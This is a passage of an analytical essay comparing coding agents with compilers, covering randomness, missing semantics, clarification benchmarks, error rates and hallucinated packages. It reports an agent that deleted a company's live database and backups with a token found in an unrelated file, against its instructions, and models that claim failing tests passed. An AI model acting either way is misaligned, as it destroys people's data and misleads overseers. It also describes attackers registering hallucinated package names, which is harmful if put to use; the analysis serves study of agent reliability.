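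Real attempts are not fully independent either. Anda and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 students each wrote their own version of a small program. Multiple versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independent mistakes would explain, and in several cases the students had made the same logical error. Engineers had hoped to protect against mistakes by running several versions side by side and taking the majority's answer, but shared mistakes weaken that protection, and would do so for agents too. Three models produced the same Python translation for Trail of Bits and none mentioned overflow, so asking a fourth similar model might have added nothing.

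### Responsibility, learning and asking for help

One participant in the discussion of vrypan's post accepted randomness as a reason not to use a language model where ordinary software would do. For work that people would otherwise do, the participant thought other objections were better, including the lack of accountability. An employer can dismiss a careless programmer and a customer can sue a contractor, but neither remedy is available against an agent.

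The Norwegian study illustrates how accountability can protect a client. Company A had underestimated the work, and halfway through, its project manager told the researchers that he was tempted to cancel the project to avoid losing more money. The company finished the job to its usual standard to protect its reputation, and Simula got a better system than it expected for the price. A coding agent lacks that incentive because it has no reputation to protect, and it loses no money on a bad job.

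Defenders reply that somebody is still responsible. A company is responsible for the software it sells, whatever tools its staff used, and the developer who merges an agent's code is responsible for it to the company. One Hacker News user lets agents handle the details of large changes and reviews the output afterwards for this reason. This settles who is held responsible when something goes wrong, but it does less to ensure care during the work, because the person with something to lose no longer writes the code and may approve more of it than anyone could read closely.

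Fowler finds that language models will report that all the tests have passed when some have failed, and he wonders how long a junior engineer could do the same before HR stepped in. People can trust a human colleague's report partly because lying about the tests has consequences. With an agent, the obvious remedy is to ignore its report and have a separate system run the tests, as many teams already do for code written by people.

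People also learn from their mistakes. A developer who has broken a program by replacing a harmless function will probably remember it for years. An agent usually starts its next session with the same model, so it benefits from the lesson only if someone has written it down where the agent will read it. Unlike memories, written lessons stay when an employee leaves, and every new session can start with them. But they are less dependable in that a model may read an instruction and still act against it.

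Asking when in doubt is the hardest of these habits to replace. Abdelwahab (2026), in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse. This is an observation from the hosting company Railway, not a measurement, and plenty of people have also tried to hide a mistake by fixing it quietly. A team can require an agent to get approval before running certain commands, but this helps only with dangers someone foresaw, while a good colleague may also ask about unforeseen ones.

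### Damage done while the agent works

Abdelwahab was writing about an accident that no inspection of finished code could have prevented. It happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder describes it in Crane (2026), *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

PocketOS had set the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to work on a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

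The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it should have asked first. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is more generated text and proves little about the cause. But nobody had asked for a deletion, and according to Crane, the agent's instructions ruled out destructive commands unless the user requested them.

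A customer who judged only the delivered code would have seen nothing wrong here. The agent could have gone on to solve the credentials problem and pass every test, and the database would still have been gone. The checks that Haldar recommends come after an attempt and rely on being able to discard a bad one and try again, but discarding the attempt would not have restored the database. The harm also did not depend on the agent being stochastic, since Railway would have carried out the same command from a fixed script with the same token.

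On Hacker News, the critic of the network analogy argued that a lost packet does limited harm, while a mistake in reasoning can do any amount. Another user replied that a corrupted packet could, in principle, make a space probe burn all its fuel, and that only the protections around the network prevent this. The user wrote that a language model, similarly, cannot delete a live database unless somebody gives it access.

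Railway has since added such a protection. Its website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, because people delete things by accident too, and the company extended the delay to commands from other software. Restricting access in advance is harder than the Hacker News reply suggests. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage, so PocketOS had unknowingly given the agent access to its live database.

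## The case that missing semantics, not randomness, is the difference

Both positions so far say randomness separates an agent from a compiler, but they disagree about whether it matters. A third group of engineers thinks randomness is the wrong property to argue about. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Van Doren (2026) denies that language models are a kind of compiler, but he thinks most people who agree with him give the wrong reason. To show this, he imagines a compiler that behaves randomly and a language model that doesn't.

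### A random compiler and a repeatable model

A processor holds the values it is working on in a small set of storage slots called registers. A compiler has to decide which value goes in which register, and often several choices would work. Van Doren imagines a compiler that makes these choices at random. Compiling the same source code twice would almost certainly produce two different files of machine code, but both would behave as the source code requires, so the compiler would be about as useful as a deterministic one.

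A compiler can therefore be trustworthy without being deterministic. One that randomised only choices that don't affect the result, such as which register to use, would lose the benefits of repeatable builds but still be safe for ordinary work. One that chose at random between adding and subtracting would be useless. The language definition determines which choices are harmless. It requires `a + b` to produce the sum, but leaves the choice of register to the compiler.

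For the repeatable model, Van Doren wrote a short script that prompts a small language model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot. The script makes the request at temperature 0, then at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, then at 0.7 without one. A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, and the same seed produces the same draws. When he ran the script again, the first two requests produced the same stories as before and the third produced a new one.

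He then asserts that a coding agent built on such a model would have all the usual problems. He didn't test this, and a robot story isn't evidence about code, but it is hard to see how a fixed seed would help. It picks one of the answers the model might have given anyway and repeats it. If a model gets a request wrong on 10% of its runs, a seed chosen in advance has a 10% chance of producing a wrong answer, and the user will get that answer every time.

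### What a Java programmer can rely on

Van Doren's own explanation is that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." The 892-page definition of Java specifies that adding 1 to the largest `int` gives the most negative one, a case that C leaves undefined. A Java programmer can rely on this without looking at the machine code. If a compiled program does anything else, the Java tools have a bug that somebody can fix.

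Users of an agent have nothing comparable to rely on. They know none of the code's properties until somebody inspects or tests it, and when the program does something they didn't want, the agent may have no fault to repair. Trail of Bits asks a translator to preserve semantics, which is possible only when the source text has a settled meaning.

Van Doren overstates the contrast a little. English sentences do have meanings, so a program that prints the weather is a wrong answer to a request to sort a list. C also leaves some behaviour open. The difference is that the C standard identifies those cases, so a careful programmer can avoid them, whereas nobody has a list of what an English request leaves open.

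A reader on Hacker News found the argument pedantic and suggested that people who call compilers deterministic really mean "semantic determinism", meaning that the program will behave as the source requires whatever instructions a correct compiler picks. Another reader thought that most complaints about randomness are really about sensitivity to wording, where a small change in the prompt gives a different result. If these readers are right, part of the dispute with the first position is about vocabulary. A fixed seed would resolve neither complaint.

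### Three programs for one request

Alperen Keles made a related argument in February 2026, in *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*. Natural language leaves details unspecified, so many different programs can satisfy the same prompt, and the model has to choose among them. Keles argues that even if the model never blundered and always delivered a reasonable program that did what the user asked, it would still have to choose the data format, the treatment of unusual cases and the level of security, and the user may not realise that there were choices to make.

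Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers from this list". The list has four rows, with the oldest first.

| Row | Name | Email | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | ana@example.com | 12 Mill Lane |
| 2 | Ana Ruiz | ana@example.com | 40 Park Road |
| 3 | Ben Cole | cole@example.com | 8 High Street |
| 4 | Mia Cole | cole@example.com | 8 High Street |

Program A treats rows with the same email address as duplicates and keeps the first:

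```
kept = {}
for row in customers:
    key = row.email
    if key not in kept:
        kept[key] = row
```

Program B changes the third line to `key = (row.name, row.email)`, so two rows are duplicates only if their names and email addresses both match. Program C has the same third line as B but leaves out the `if`, so each later duplicate replaces the earlier one and only the last remains.

| | Ana's address | Mia Cole |
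|---|---|---|
| **Program A** | 12 Mill Lane | Removed |
| **Program B** | 12 Mill Lane | Kept |
| **Program C** | 40 Park Road | Kept |

All three satisfy the request. If Ben and Mia are a couple who share an email address, A has deleted a customer. If Ana has moved house, both A and B will send her parcels to her old home. If the owner only wants to avoid emailing anyone twice, A may be exactly right.

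Two more sentences would leave only program C and its many variants. "Two rows are the same customer only if both the name and the email address match" rules out A, and "If a customer has several rows, keep the last one" rules out B. The remaining variants could still differ in, for example, whether they treat `Ana@example.com` and `ana@example.com` as the same address.

Making the agent deterministic would not have helped the owner, because an agent that wrote A every time would remove Mia every time. If the agent wrote A on one run and C on the next, an owner who compared the results might at least notice that the request was unclear.

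### Who repairs a compiler

After reading Keles's post, Eline (2026) argued from a different angle in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* that people can rely on the major compilers despite their bugs because they are "artifacts of a software community". When somebody reports a bug, the developers can find and fix the faulty code, and they add a test that will fail if the bug comes back. Nobody can yet trace a language model's mistake to particular weights, the numbers the model learned in training, or adjust those weights to remove only that mistake.

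The YAML file format shows why a definition is not enough without this kind of upkeep. Gabriella Gonzalez points out in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that YAML has an extremely detailed specification and a set of official tests, yet the vast majority of programs that read the format still don't follow the specification fully. The maintainers also need the definition to decide whether a complaint describes a bug or a misunderstanding.

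The contrast is partly a matter of degree. A model's developers can train it further on the cases it got wrong and test it again before release, although the new version may fail on something the old one got right. Eline's argument also applies only to the agent, not to its saved code, which a team can repair and test like any other program.

### Vague clients and good contractors

Human clients also write vague requests. If the shop owner asked a contractor to remove duplicate customers, the contractor would have to choose among the same three programs, yet people have gotten useful software from contractors for decades.

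This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks missing semantics makes agents worse than people, but Van Doren and Keles were comparing agents with compilers. A human programmer isn't a compiler either, so their argument explains why a client has to check the work of both. Whether an agent does as well as a contractor depends on how each handles the gaps in the request. A good contractor would ask the owner what counts as a duplicate, or look at how the shop uses the list.

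Marc Brooker thinks agents can take part in the same process. On Marc's Blog (2025), he describes a specification as something people build up in conversation, with sketches, examples and corrections, and says language models let programmers include their computers in that conversation. The developer objects to part of what the agent has made, and the next version is closer to what the developer wants. Brooker considers this much richer than writing a program in English and handing it over once.

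### Do agents ask?

Agents can recover a lot of missing information by asking questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a second language model that had the full requirements. The agent then wrote the software without further contact. It succeeded at a task only if its program passed every acceptance test. For two of the models, the researchers also ran the tasks in two other conditions, one with no client and one with the full requirements supplied at the start.

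| | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| **GLM-5.3 Flash** | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions. The results without questions probably exaggerate how much a vague request lowers the pass rate, because the tests relied on details, such as how to start the program, that an agent might have no way to guess. The agents were also explicitly told to ask about such details, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

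Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, let the model choose whether to ask a question or write the program. They used 419 programming problems from which annotators had deleted one to three necessary details, and each missing detail had a key question that would recover it. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the key questions, and the average for four models was 19%.

An earlier experiment on the same problems is directly relevant to Van Doren's repeatable model. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), Fang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for all six models they tested. The problems needed about 1.6 questions each on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29, and 0.24 with extended reasoning turned on. So the models still guessed with the usual source of randomness switched off. However, these were older models, and the problems were short puzzles with deliberate gaps.

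*CONTRA* also offers a way to decide which questions are worth asking the user. For each possible question, the system drafts two plausible answers and has the model write three programs for each. It runs all six on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups consistently give different results on at least one input. For the shop's list, this check would keep a question about which of Ana's rows to retain but drop one about what to call a variable. With this method, the four models asked 38% of the key questions on average, twice as many as before, and a slightly larger share of their questions was useful.

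In a large project, gaps often appear only after work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five hidden gaps in each task and let agents ask for help at any point. When four leading models of the time had all the information, they completed 67% to 85% of the software engineering tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they completed 1% to 9%. The test was harsh because an agent that missed a single gap failed the task. These figures are from April 2026 and are out of date. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, now lists scores of 65 for GPT-6 Astra and 80 for Muse Wonder 1.0, well above what any of the April models achieved when they had to ask. Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model's performance by training it to ask better questions, so asking good questions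 looks like a skill that developers can teach.

Agents do ask questions in everyday use. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, 35% of the time it did so to offer the user a choice of approaches, and 13% of the time to clarify a vague request. Anthropic adds that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments. The figures also leave out cases where Claude should have asked but carried on.

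### Clues in the project

An agent can fill some gaps in an instruction without asking the user, because the answer is already in the project. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions between developers and agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred from the project 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

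Their main example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, in which the agent could work out every missing requirement from the code, the records or a trial run. The success rates of eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were still 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with complete instructions. In most failures, the agent never opened the relevant record, saw the evidence but didn't use it, or fixed only the case the user mentioned and missed the rule behind it. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed narrowed the gap but didn't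 close it.

How well questions work also depends on the client. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, gave six models requests that averaged 13 tokens and stood for 193 requirements. The models questioned simulated clients and then wrote a requirements document. On a scale where 1 means the document covers every requirement correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.84 with a client who gave expert answers, 0.68 with a vague one and 0.66 with one who kept changing their mind. Human contractors' scores might well fall as much, but the researchers didn't test any contractors.

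In a discussion of Keles's post on the forum Lobsters, one user described a sensible rule for such cases. If somebody is there to answer, the agent should ask. If it is working alone, it should make a judgement and record it, so that the user can review it with the finished work. The shop owner would then at least read that the agent had treated Ben and Mia as one person.

### When a prompt becomes a program

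Van Doren doubts that users would gain much by trying to write prompts without these gaps. A prompt with its own semantics starts to look like a programming language, and its author is back to writing code by hand. Another tool would also have to check that the model had followed those semantics.

Gonzalez tested a specification that OpenAI published for Symphony, a program that manages coding agents. OpenAI had invited people to have an agent build Symphony in any language they liked. The specification lists the database fields one by one, gives a formula for the delay between retries and includes passages that are more or less code. It is about a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program. Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell, a less common language. The result had several bugs, and when Gonzalez gave it the simple job of creating an empty repository, it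 kept running without making progress. This was one attempt, but the specification was far more detailed than most prompts.

Hillel Wayne disagrees that a sufficient specification has to turn into code. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, he treats a specification as the set of all programs that satisfy it. Each added sentence makes the set smaller, and whoever is writing the specification can stop once they would be content with any reasonable program left in the set. Somebody who wants a tool to convert miles to kilometres, for example, may not care whether the answer appears in a box or a pop-up.

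The length of such a specification depends on the task. The two sentences the shop owner needed are about as long as the program, which supports Gonzalez. But "return the same items in ascending order" is much shorter than a fast sorting program and doesn't specify the method. Programmers can also write such statements in a formal notation that a computer can check. In either form, the author has to know what they care about, and the shop owner may not think about couples who share an email address until Mia complains.

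### No error rate without a specification

Suppose the agent writes programs A, B and C equally often. All three satisfy the owner's original request, so the agent's error rate by runs is 0%. Adding the two extra sentences to the request raises the error rate to 67%, even though the agent and its programs stay the same.

The view that only the correctness of the finished code matters therefore depends on somebody defining what counts as correct. Simula did this for its contractors with a written specification and acceptance tests. Li and colleagues could tell that GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 of 100 jobs without a client only because they had set the full requirements and tests beforehand.

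Clients can also supply the standard afterwards, by looking at the result and objecting to it. This works when the problem is easy to see. With four rows, the owner would notice at once that Mia was missing. With 40,000 rows, the owner might not find out until Mia complained.

Published error rates for agents also depend on written requirements, since each one measures agreement with the requirements set out in a benchmark. These rates may be a poor guide for someone whose requests are much vaguer.

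## How much of an agent's error is due to randomness

A benchmark's requirements stay the same between runs, so researchers can give an agent the same task many times and see which failures recur. These requirements may, however, be tidier than real requests.

A *random error* appears on only some runs, like the `<=` that the model in the price-adding example samples 27% of the time. A *systematic error* recurs on every run, or nearly every run, for instance because the model lacks a fact it needs or misreads the request the same way each time. If most of an agent's errors are systematic, making the agent deterministic won't remove them.

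### Ten tasks, three failures

Suppose an agent always solves six of ten tasks, solves another two half the time and never solves the last two. The simplest measure of its success is the average share of tasks it solves in one run. Researchers also use pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^3, the chance that all three do.

| | One run | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
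|---|---|---|---|
| **Six tasks it always solves** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Two tasks it solves half the time** | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| **Two tasks it never solves** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All ten tasks** | 70% | 77.5% | 62.5% |

On average, the agent fails the two tasks it can't do and one of the two it solves half the time, so two of the three expected failures per run are systematic. With more attempts at each task, the average chance of at least one success rises towards 80% and the average chance of succeeding every time falls towards 60%. Neither goes any further, because randomness affects only two of the ten tasks.

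Now suppose the user fixes the seed, so that each of the two uncertain tasks either succeeds every time or fails every time. The total number of failures is two if both tasks succeed (a 1 in 4 chance), three if only one does (1 in 2), and four if neither does (1 in 4). The expected number is still three, but the same tasks now fail on every run. This makes the failures easier to learn and avoid, but retrying no longer helps. Without the fixed seed, the agent would have a 7 in 8 chance of solving each uncertain task within three attempts.

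Any measured split between random and systematic errors depends partly on how many times each task is attempted. If an agent solves a task one time in twenty, three attempts will all fail 86% of the time, and the failure will look systematic.

### Running the same agents 60,000 times

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this on a large scale in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a problem reported in a real open-source project. Automated tests decide whether the fix works. They tested three models with public weights, each in two harnesses (which they call scaffolds) and at two temperatures, and ran all 500 tasks ten times for each of the twelve combinations.

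Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. The ten-task example gives a similar figure when scaled up to 500 tasks. The agent would have an even chance of solving 100 of them, and the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about three points. The totals are fairly steady because a failure on one task is often offset by a success on another.

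Individual tasks are less steady. The researchers' figures for five attempts show how many tasks depended on luck.

| | Average for one run | Solved all five times | Solved some of the time | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness** | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| **DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness** | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |

These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much of the error is random. If Devstral-2 fails a task, there is a 65% chance that its next four attempts will all fail too. The chance is 72% for DeepSWE-preview and 69% for the imaginary agent with ten tasks. So around two-thirds of these agents' failures were on tasks they failed all five times, and the remaining third were on tasks they solved at least once.

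The true systematic share is probably somewhat lower, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will still fail it five times in a row 59% of the time. The models are also weaker than today's best. A stronger agent fails less often, but we can't tell from these figures whether its remaining failures would be more or less repeatable.

The choice of harness affected the results much more than randomness did. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other, a gap almost five times as wide as the largest spread between runs. Most of that gap came from the conventional software around the model rather than from the model's randomness.

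Randomness makes small improvements hard to measure. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants a good chance of detecting a two-point improvement should run each version of an agent about nine times, or 36 times for a one-point improvement. If a developer changes an agent's instructions, runs the benchmark once and sees a two-point gain, the gain may be due to chance.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

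In the KTH experiment, the same prompt sometimes produced different outputs at temperature 0, even though the software always picks the highest-scoring token at that setting. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs at temperature 0 in the R2E-Gym harness.

This happens because computers store fractions to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in running language models. The true sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is 1.0043. Adding the two small numbers first and then the 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078 and rounding discards each small number.

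A model computes every token's score from many sums like this. The rounding errors are tiny and usually harmless, but they can swap the top two tokens when the tokens' scores are nearly equal. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. At temperature 0, the two runs therefore produced different words, and the rest of each answer continued from that word.

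A server can add the same numbers in a different order for identical requests because it processes several customers' requests together, in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch's size affects how the software splits up a long sum. The same prompt may therefore get one answer at a quiet time and another at a busy one. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that this changing load is the main cause of the variation. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor finishes its parallel calculations, which the company says is rarely the main cause.

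Such a server may be strictly deterministic if the other customers' requests count as part of its input. But a user can't see or control those requests, so in practice the output is stochastic.

Hardware also affects accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve set-ups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of processors. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, or nearly three problems. The effect on easy programming problems was smaller, from 0.8 to 2.3 points depending on the model. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on the mathematics problems and fell below 0.4 points on the programming ones. The extra digits make near-ties less likely to flip but don't rule it out.

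Thinking Machines removed the effect by rewriting the operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that the sums for one request follow the same order whatever else is in the batch. Its engineers released the code and used it to run the model Qwen3-8B deterministically. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs without such a fix and only one with it, and that the fix added about 34% overhead. Morph sells a model for editing code and promotes repeatability as an advantage.

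A team that runs its own model can get repeatable output if it accepts slower processing. Fowler could then reproduce a fault by running the same input again, which he misses from Fortran. This would not work across model updates, and customers of a hosted service can't make the provider run its model this way.

### How a small difference grows

Small differences between runs can grow over the many steps of an agent's loop. When Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs by DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness, the first different token was typically at position 5 at temperature 1 and at position 56 at temperature 0, both near the start of the work.

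One of their examples involves Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The task was to add a method to a class that divides long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

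A single pair of runs can't prove that the choice of verb decided the result, because either run might have gone wrong or recovered later. The failure was also easy to detect, since Python reports a syntax error as soon as someone runs the file. An agent that checked its work would have had a chance to fix the error, whatever its first few words had been.

### Less variation, much the same error rate

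In the best-known early study of this randomness, *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to solve 829 programming problems five times each. They ran each problem's five programs on the same tests and counted the problems for which no test gave the same output all five times.

| Problem set | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
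|---|---|---|
| **CodeContests (hardest)** | 76% | 44% |
| **APPS** | 51% | 27% |
| **HumanEval (easiest)** | 48% | 18% |

Lowering the temperature made the programs much more alike but did not make them more correct. On CodeContests, the average program passed 16% of its tests at temperature 1 and 15% at temperature 0. GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with 46% of the CodeContests problems in the worst category for consistency instead of 76%, but its programs passed only 14% of the tests.

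Newer models are more consistent, at least on easy problems. When Ouyang and colleagues compared pairs of programs that GPT-3.5 wrote for the same HumanEval problem, the outputs differed on about a third of the tests. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 16 mostly newer models, in which the outputs differed on about 6% of inputs. That study used a lower temperature and different inputs, which may account for part of the drop. The KTH results show that considerable variation remains on longer tasks.

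Lowering an agent's temperature can make it perform worse. Devstral-2 did equally well at temperatures 0.2 and 0, but DeepSWE-preview did much worse at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. In the nano-agent harness, the better-documented case, its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so its error rate by runs rose from about 69% to 80%. In the other harness, its score fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that this model solves more problems when chance leads it to try different approaches.

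Token probabilities also help show how much error is random, because a model that gives every token of a wrong program a high probability will tend to write something similar on the next run. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) measured these probabilities in four small open models. On an extended version of HumanEval, the average token probability was 96.2% in CodeLlama's correct programs and 95.6% in its wrong ones. The least likely tenth of the tokens differed a little more, averaging 70% in correct programs and 65% in wrong ones.

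On a harder set of problems that involve many software libraries, CodeLlama's confidence was higher when its programs were wrong. None of the programs in the most confident quarter passed their tests. These are old models with about seven or eight billion weights, and average confidence can be high even when a single token, such as a stray `<=`, is wrong. Still, the pattern doesn't fit the idea that wrong programs mostly come from unlucky draws.

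### Invented packages that keep coming back

A recurring error can be more dangerous than a random one if somebody else can predict it. The clearest example is that language models sometimes write code that depends on a package that doesn't exist. Packages are ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. The main collections are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and anybody can upload a package to either.

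Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and checked the package names against the two collections. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%, so both kinds of error were common. The remaining 18% fell in between.

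An attacker can exploit recurring names by asking a model ordinary programming questions, noting which invented package names keep appearing, and uploading a malicious package under one of them. Eventually another programmer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, which can run the attacker's code during installation. A name that the model produces only once is of little use to the attacker, because another programmer is unlikely to get it.

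The attack also makes the error harder to notice. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the programmer learns that the package doesn't exist. Once an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds, and checking that the package exists no longer offers protection.

In an early test, the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept recommending `huggingface-cli`, a wrong name for a real tool, and published a harmless package under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. That figure doesn't show how many of the downloads followed a model's advice, but it shows that a package with a plausible wrong name can be downloaded often.

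Randomness contributes to invented package names at extreme settings. Spracklen and colleagues found that for OpenAI's models, invented names increased only slightly between temperatures 0 and 1, then sharply between 1 and 2. Some open models allow much higher temperatures, and at the top of the range they invented more packages than they got right. At ordinary settings, however, preventing the models from drawing unlikely tokens slightly raised the share of invented names.

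A better-informed model helps more. As an indication of how much, the larger models in each family tested in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had hallucination rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than the smaller ones. All eight models still hallucinated some packages.

The leading developers have not eliminated it either. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats the original experiment with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and reports rates similar to those of the best commercial models of 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so asking a second model would not have exposed those. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. But publishing a list of invented names did not measurably speed up their registration, so attackers don't seem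 to have rushed to use the list.

Asking a model the same question again is a poor way to find an error that recurs, but asking a different question may work. When Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a package name and asked whether it was valid, three of them were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented. So a model can keep recommending a package name that it would reject if asked whether the name was valid.

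### Disagreement as a warning

Fowler advises asking for code more than once and comparing the answers, which makes use of randomness. Valentin and colleagues turned the same idea into a measure they call incoherence.

Let E be the chance that a program from the model gives a wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Let I, the incoherence, be the chance that two programs the model wrote separately give different outputs on the same input. If each input has exactly one right output, then whenever two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong can't be more than E + E, so

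I ≤ 2E.

If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, for example, the model's error on that task must be at least 5%. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The researchers had each of their 16 models write ten programs for each of 590 short Python problems. They ran the programs on 1,000 automatically generated inputs per problem, looked for disagreements, and then checked the method against known correct programs. It detected an error in 69% of the faulty cases in one problem set, MBPP, and 66% in the other, HumanEval. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how often they were wrong, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

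More programs find more errors, but with diminishing returns. These are the results for GPT-4o on the 426 MBPP problems.

| Programs per problem | Total cost | Faulty cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | $0.87 | 0% |
| **2** | $1.76 | 40% |
| **10** | $8.81 | 72% |
| **50** | $43.95 | 81% |

With ten programs per problem, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 also increased the detection rate on MBPP from 54% to 81%. A perfectly repeatable model would write the same program ten times, so comparing the programs would find nothing. Anyone who makes an agent deterministic loses this check unless they vary the prompt or use several models.

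The programs must be compared by what they do, since `i < n` and `i <= n - 1` differ as text but have the same effect. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried several measures of how similar a model's programs looked. Given one failing and one passing program, these measures identified the failing one between 51% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Valentin and colleagues say that their method never raises a false alarm, which is true if each input has one right output. The shop owner's request to remove duplicate customers allowed more than one, so a disagreement there would reveal a gap in the request rather than a mistake in the code.

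The method can miss errors that all the programs share. When all ten programs gave the same outputs, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% for all the problems, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Some of these cases may come from unclear problem descriptions or mistakes in the reference programs. But the inequality also allows for a model that is wrong in the same way every time, so that its programs never disagree.

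Comparing a model's programs across runs reveals some systematic failures, because a model that never solves a problem may fail differently each time, and its wrong programs will then disagree with one another. The comparison does not detect errors that every program shares. If a model recommends the same invented package ten times out of ten, its answers will agree perfectly.

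## Whether agents make more mistakes than people, and different ones

A team choosing between an agent and a programmer wants to know which makes more mistakes. The answer matters even to people who judge only the finished code, since their checks will miss some faults. Several research groups have compared the two, but their findings conflict, largely because they counted different things.

### What a fair comparison needs

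In a fair comparison, people and models get the same tasks in the same words, and all the programs go through the same checks. The researchers also need to know who wrote each program and how skilled the people were. Few studies meet all these conditions. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, built software for running such comparisons, and their trial run shows how easily the comparisons go wrong.

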